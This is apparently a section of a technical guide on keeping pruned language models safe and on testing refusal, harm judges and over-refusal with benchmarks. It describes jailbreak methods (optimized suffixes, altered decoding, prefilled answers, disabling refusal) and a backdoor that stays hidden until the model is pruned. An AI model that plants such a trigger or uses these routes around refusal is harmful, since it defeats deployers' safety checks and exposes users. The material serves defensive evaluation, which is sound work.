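| Fine-tuning on safety examples | Requests similar to the examples | Unfamiliar or disguised requests | None |
| Safety prompt at deployment only | Loss of refusal after task training | Some optimized attacks | Extra text to process |
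| HyperSafe | Direct harmful requests | Harmful answers to innocent questions | A small classifier |
| Honesty steering | Dishonesty caused by prompts or training | Refusal is untested | A short calculation per token |

Pruning and fine-tuning are the only safeguards in the table that stay with a model when someone downloads its weights. The other three depend on whoever runs the model to apply them. A company that keeps its weights private can use all five, and those three are easier to remove than pruning or fine-tuning if they cause problems.

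Safeguards with different gaps might complement one another. A classifier could stop harmful requests before they reach a pruned model, and if it missed one, pruning could make the model's answer less useful. Combining two methods that both work by increasing refusals would add less protection and could make over-refusal worse.

### Unlearning and backdoors

Machine unlearning tries to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain training data. Orgad and colleagues cite earlier work that used pruning to remove memorized text or unwanted abilities, but they distinguish their aim from unlearning. Their pruned models kept most of the dangerous knowledge. Anyone who needs that knowledge removed will need an additional method, and should test whether brief training brings it back.

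A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker has trained into a model and that appears only with a hidden trigger. Zhang and colleagues' one-refusal repair greatly reduced harmful answers to one such trigger without any pruning. Compression can also act as a trigger. In *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, Egashira et al. hid harmful behaviour in weights that pruning was likely to keep and used weights that it was likely to remove to cancel the effect. The model seemed normal until someone pruned it, after which jailbreaks succeeded up to 95.7% of the time. A safety test on the unpruned download would not detect this attack.

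### A workable order

The following order fits the available evidence, but no experiment has tested the whole sequence. A team can skip any step it doesn't need.

1. **Compress by pruning before instruction training.** Xu and colleagues' results support this order for task performance, but not for refusal. If quantization saves enough memory, it is the better choice.
2. **Apply targeted pruning to the aligned model before training it on a task.** Orgad and colleagues tested this on three models, with both harmless data and bad advice. They did not compare it with pruning after the training. Antidote prunes at that later point, but its different method and models make the results hard to compare.
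3. **Train on the task with safety examples and without the safety prompt.** Lyu and colleagues tested this on a model that nobody had pruned. A pruned model may already refuse too often, so it makes sense to start with fewer refusals and include harmless requests that sound dangerous.
4. **Repair the model only if it has become less safe.** Training on one or a few refusals has worked on unpruned models, but its effect on pruned models is unknown.
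5. **Quantize the finished model if necessary.** Si and colleagues successfully pruned a model that was already stored at 8 bits per weight. Xu and colleagues note that quantization can also follow pruning, but they did not test the two together.
6. **Add the safety prompt, then any classifier or steering.** The evidence for adding the prompt after training with safety examples is direct. Using a classifier or steering with a pruned model is untested. Heavy pruning can shift the refusal direction, as Chhabra and Khalili found, so any steering direction should come from the pruned model or at least be checked on it.

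## Testing the changed model

Any step in that order can change how often a model refuses and how well it works, so a team needs to run the same tests before the first step and after each later one. A sensible plan has six parts:

1. Fix the test conditions and record the original model's results.
2. Send harmful requests, both plainly and under attack.
3. Send harmless requests that look harmful.
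4. Run general benchmarks.
5. Run the team's own task.
6. Train a copy of the changed model on ordinary data and repeat the tests.

### The same conditions before and after

Published scores are no substitute for testing the original model, because a small difference in setup can matter more than the change itself. In their study of compressed models, Chhabra and Khalili defined attack success in three ways, using the same 100 AdvBench requests each time:

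- **Plain requests:** the model answers each request once.
- **Optimized suffixes:** the attacker adds a string of characters that a search program has found.
- **Altered decoding:** the attacker changes the settings that control how the program picks each token, and the model answers each request five times.

They ran the altered-decoding test both with and without the markers that normally surround a user's request, but ran the plain test only without them. The table shows attack success for Llama-2-7B-Chat before and after half its weights were removed.

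| Test | Unpruned | Wanda | Magnitude pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 16% | 17% | 60% |
| Optimized suffixes | 9% | 24% | 35% |
| Altered decoding, with markers | 0.6% | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| Altered decoding, without markers | 27% | 31.6% | 49.6% |

Magnitude pruning seems to make the model almost four times as unsafe on plain requests, but the same pruned model looks almost perfectly safe with altered decoding and the usual markers. Leaving out the markers raised the unpruned model's rate by 26 percentage points, far more than Wanda pruning did in any test. The tests should therefore use the conversation format, safety prompt and decoding settings that users will encounter, and keep them the same throughout.

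### Choosing harmful requests and attacks

Plain requests show how the model treats someone who makes no effort to get around its refusals. They can hide an improvement if the original model already refused nearly all of them. Attacks leave more room to measure improvement, but a model that resists one attack may not resist another. The relevant attacks are role play, rewritten requests and optimized suffixes if users can only send prompts. If anyone can download the weights, the team also needs to test the model with the first words of its answer supplied and with refusal disabled.

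The quality of the test requests matters too. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found that 24 of AdvBench's 520 requests are for bomb-making instructions. Another collection includes a question about marijuana edibles, which are legal in many places, so a sensible answer would count as a failure. Their own set contains 313 distinct requests in six categories. Major models refused all of them. A person with internet access could write a good answer to any of the requests within an hour, which makes the answers easy to check.

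A team with users in several languages needs to test the model in each one. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), GPT-4o rated 9 of Llama 3 8B's 314 English answers as unsafe, compared with 129 of 311 in Swahili. It labelled another 94 Swahili answers invalid. Counting those as safe would have made the model look safer only because its Swahili was poor, so invalid answers need their own label.

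### Refusal phrases, classifiers and graded scores

Phrase matching counts an answer as harmful unless it contains a phrase such as "I cannot". It is cheap and repeatable, but it counts nonsense as harmful and a harmful answer with a warning as safe. A trained classifier, such as the one released with HarmBench, labels each answer as harmful or not. A graded score also measures how useful the answer would be to an attacker. StrongREJECT calculates it as

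score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A language model rates how specific and how persuasive the answer is from 1 to 5, and the program rescales both ratings to between 0 and 1. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 2 for persuasiveness scores (0.75 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.5.

An average harm score of 0.1 could mean that one answer in ten is fully harmful or that every answer is slightly harmful, so it helps to also report the share of answers above a threshold.

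Souly and colleagues compared these methods with human ratings of 1,361 answers to requests that used 17 jailbreaks. All scores run from 0 to 1. The last column shows how well each method's ranking of the jailbreaks matched the human ranking, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Average bias | Average size of error | Match with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | +0.484 | 0.580 | −0.394 |
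| OpenAI's moderation service | −0.161 | 0.197 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT with a language model | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.846 |
| StrongREJECT as a small trained model | −0.023 | 0.084 | 0.900 |

Phrase matching overestimated how harmful the answers were and tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order. Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks that get past refusal often make the answers worse. An earlier paper reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked 43% of the time against GPT-4, but when they tried it, most of the answers were vacuous or incoherent.

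Combining scoring methods doesn't always remove their errors. Si and colleagues combined Llama Guard 4 with a list of refusal phrases and counted any answer containing "illegal" or "Sorry" as safe. If pruning makes a model add more warnings, this rule exaggerates the improvement.

### How often automated judges are wrong

StrongREJECT's developers ran the comparison above, but a later independent test also favoured their method. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers. On the first set, StrongREJECT agreed with the human labels 89.5% of the time and the HarmBench classifier 88.3%. JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores each part, reached 92.3% and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the failed attacks as successful. JADES's developers had built that set, but JADES also did best on the second,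 with 95.2%.

When harmful answers are rare, a poor judge can still have high accuracy. Only 73 of the 330 answers in the second set were successful attacks, so a judge that never flagged anything would have been right 77.9% of the time. JailbreakBench's judge was right 85.5% of the time, but more than a third of the answers it flagged were failed attacks.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four judges performed only slightly better than chance on average. The HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests. However, people labelled only answers that StrongREJECT had scored above 0.5, which excluded the clear refusals that any judge can recognise. They also counted an attempt to comply as harmful even if the information was wrong, whereas StrongREJECT gives higher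 scores for useful information. The result therefore suggests that judges are unreliable on doubtful answers, but it doesn't estimate their error rate over a whole test.

Of the 6,642 answers that StrongREJECT flagged, people considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. (The paper attaches the percentages to the wrong groups.) False alarms are especially common when an attack makes many attempts and needs only one success. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, the probability of at least one false alarm in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

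Judge errors also distort a comparison before and after a safety change. The share of answers that a judge flags is

flagged = (detection rate × harmful share) + (false-alarm rate × harmless share)

Suppose a judge detects 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If pruning lowers the true rate of harmful answers from 20% to 1%, the flagged share falls from 22% to about 5.9%, so a twentyfold improvement looks less than fourfold. The share of flagged answers that are actually harmful falls from 82% to 15%.

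*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends multiplying the reported attack success by the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful. The team has to measure that share separately for the original and the changed model. This correction doesn't account for harmful answers that the judge missed.

The best check is to read every flagged answer and a random sample of the others. After a successful safety change, the judge should flag few answers, so this takes little time.

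A second judge helps find doubtful answers, but it can't replace reading them. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) used two judges to score the answers of 21 open models. The judges' over-refusal rates for the models correlated at 0.990, but their rates of harmful answers correlated at only 0.356. One judge put Llama 3.1 8B's harmful rate at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. Agreement doesn't prove that judges are right either, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of request on which its four judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong.

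A judge also needs testing on ordinary answers. Bianchi and colleagues trained their harm scorer only on conversations in which people tried to draw out harmful answers, and it then rated replies to ordinary instructions as harmful. Adding 2,000 helpful examples to its training corrected this.

### What zero harmful answers can prove

Suppose the changed model gives no harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. If its true rate of harmful answers is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³³⁰. Setting that probability to 5% gives the highest rate that the test can't rule out at 95% confidence:

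p = 1 − 0.05^(1/330) ≈ 0.9%

At that rate, a million such requests would produce about 9,000 harmful answers. When a test of n requests finds no failures, the highest failure rate it can't rule out is about 3/n. A team therefore needs about 3,000 requests to rule out a rate above 0.1%, and about 30,000 to rule out one above 0.01%. The same rule applies when a team reads answers that the judge didn't flag. If it reads 100 and finds none harmful, up to 3% of the rest could still be harmful.

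The calculation assumes that the requests are independent and resemble those the model will receive. Near-copies of a request and repeated answers to one request add less information than the same number of independent requests. Si and colleagues sampled three answers per request, so their 600 answers came from only 200 requests. However, repeated answers help estimate whether a persistent attacker will eventually succeed.

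When both versions of a model answer the same requests, only the requests whose result changed are evidence of a difference between the versions. Li and colleagues' repair of pruned Llama-3.1 reduced harmful answers from 23 to 19 out of 100. Even if four answers became safe and none became harmful, the probability of a result this one-sided by chance would be 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%. If all the changes are in the same direction, at least six are needed to bring that probability below 5%. Tests with ten requests, like the one behind the reported gain from light pruning, can therefore rarely show whether a model became safer.

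### Overlap between training and test requests

A model can do well on a test because the test requests resemble the examples used to change it. A random split of AdvBench into 100 test requests and 420 calibration requests, the sizes Chhabra and Khalili used, would put about five bomb-making requests in the test set and about 19 in the calibration set. Removing exact duplicates would leave most of this overlap.

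Si and colleagues checked whether their calibration requests overlapped with HarmBench using ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. The average similarity was 0.45, and they found no near-identical pairs. This check can miss paraphrases, so it helps to also compare the requests by meaning and read the closest matches for each test request.

The stronger precaution is to leave at least one type of harm out of the calibration or training data and test on it. Otherwise, the team can't tell whether the model has become safer in general or only on the subjects it was changed on. A test set from another source also helps. On HarmBench, Si and colleagues' pruned Mistral-7B seemed to give unsafe answers only on misinformation, but its nine unsafe answers on another collection, down from 188, included malware, fraud and privacy violations.

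### Harmless requests that look harmful

A higher refusal rate doesn't show that a model has improved. Suppose the rate rises by 15 percentage points for both harmful requests (from 80% to 95%) and harmless ones (from 5% to 20%). The model may simply have become more cautious about everything.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless requests of ten types, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). It also includes 200 harmful counterparts, such as how to kill a person, to catch models that comply with everything. It separates full refusals from partial ones, in which the model objects but still gives some help. Llama 2 70B, with its original safety prompt, fully refused 38% of the harmless requests and partly refused another 21.6%. Its over-refusal rate is therefore 38% if only full refusals count and about 60% if partial ones do too.

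A low average refusal rate can hide frequent refusals of one type of request. GPT-4 fully refused only 6.4% of the harmless requests overall, but it refused 52% of those about the private details of fictional characters.

XSTest has become too easy for some models. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) report in *OR-Bench* that Llama 3 70B properly answers nearly all of XSTest's harmless requests. They used a language model to rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones, and kept those that a majority of three other models classified as safe. OR-Bench contains 80,000 of these requests, including a harder subset of about 1,000, and a separate set of 600 harmful requests.

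Some of the "harmless" requests are probably harmful. Cui and colleagues estimate the share at 1.8%, based on the moderators' error rates and assuming that one request in ten was harmful before filtering. The share is probably higher in the hard subset, which contains only requests that at least three leading models refused. A team should read some of the refused requests before treating every refusal as a mistake. *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025) generates difficult harmless requests for each model instead of relying on one fixed set, and combines them into a collection of 450,000.

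Phrase matching works much better here than for harm, because it only has to detect whether the model refused. On samples from OR-Bench, its results differed from GPT-4's by 2.4% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1.2% for Llama 3 70B.

Studies differ on how closely safety and over-refusal are linked. Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 across 32 models between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful answers. The results differ partly because Cui and colleagues counted refusals of harmful requests, while Al Hasan and Biswas counted unsafe answers. A model could pass Al Hasan and Biswas's test by responding safely without refusing.

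In Al Hasan and Biswas's tests, Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless requests but gave harmful answers to 11.7% of harmful ones. The corresponding rates for Qwen2.5-7B were 0.8% and 0.16%. Both results are reasons to measure the two rates separately.

### General benchmarks and the team's own task

General benchmarks show whether a change has caused unintended damage to a model's abilities. A useful selection covers instruction following, mathematics, programming and written answers, because these can decline while multiple-choice scores stay the same. For a reasoning model, the answer length limit must be high enough for complete solutions. Perplexity on ordinary text is a quick way to detect serious damage, but it doesn't measure refusals.

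Even a rating of written answers can miss a severe problem. One such rating missed that Mistral-7B refused all harmless requests after training with circuit breakers.

The team's own task needs a separate test with prompts that nobody used for training or for choosing the settings. The team should count refusals and wrong answers separately. Both lower accuracy, but extra harmless examples may fix refusals, while wrong answers suggest that the change has damaged an ability. The prompts should include legitimate requests that are close to a forbidden subject, like the finance questions that pruned Llama refused.

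### Retesting after ordinary training

If the team or its customers will train the model again, the safety change has to last through that training. To check this, the team can train copies of both the original and the changed model on the same ordinary data, with the same settings, and repeat all the tests. Without the retrained original for comparison, the team can't tell how much protection the change still provides.

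The tests should cover fine-tuning on more than one task, because training on code can weaken refusal much more than training on mathematics. They should also include prompts in the format of the new training data, since misbehaviour may return in that format alone. If the team compares good and bad examples, the answers should be similar in length, because a difference in length once made a repair look almost instant.

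A model that stays safe after ordinary training may still become unsafe if someone deliberately trains it on harmful examples. Such training largely restored harmful answers in pruned models. A team that releases a model's weights needs to test for this separately.

### Symptoms and likely causes

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Low toxicity and high perplexity | The model writes broken text | Read the answers |
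| Low attack success and high over-refusal | The model has become more cautious in general | Compare refusals of matched harmful and harmless requests |
| Safe on plain requests but not when the tester supplies the first words | The model refuses more but can still write harmful answers | Test with refusal disabled |
| Many successes by phrase matching but low graded scores | Nonsense or evasive answers without a refusal phrase | Label broken answers separately |
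| Few successes by phrase matching but many by a classifier | Harmful answers that include warnings | Read the answers on which the two disagree |
| Safe on one collection but not on another | Overlap with the training data, or a type of harm it didn't cover | Test on a type of harm left out of training |
| Normal benchmark scores but poor results on the team's task | Refusals in that subject, or damage to an ability that the benchmarks don't cover | Count refusals and errors separately |
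| Safe at first but not after ordinary training | The new training has weakened refusal | Give the original model the same training and compare |
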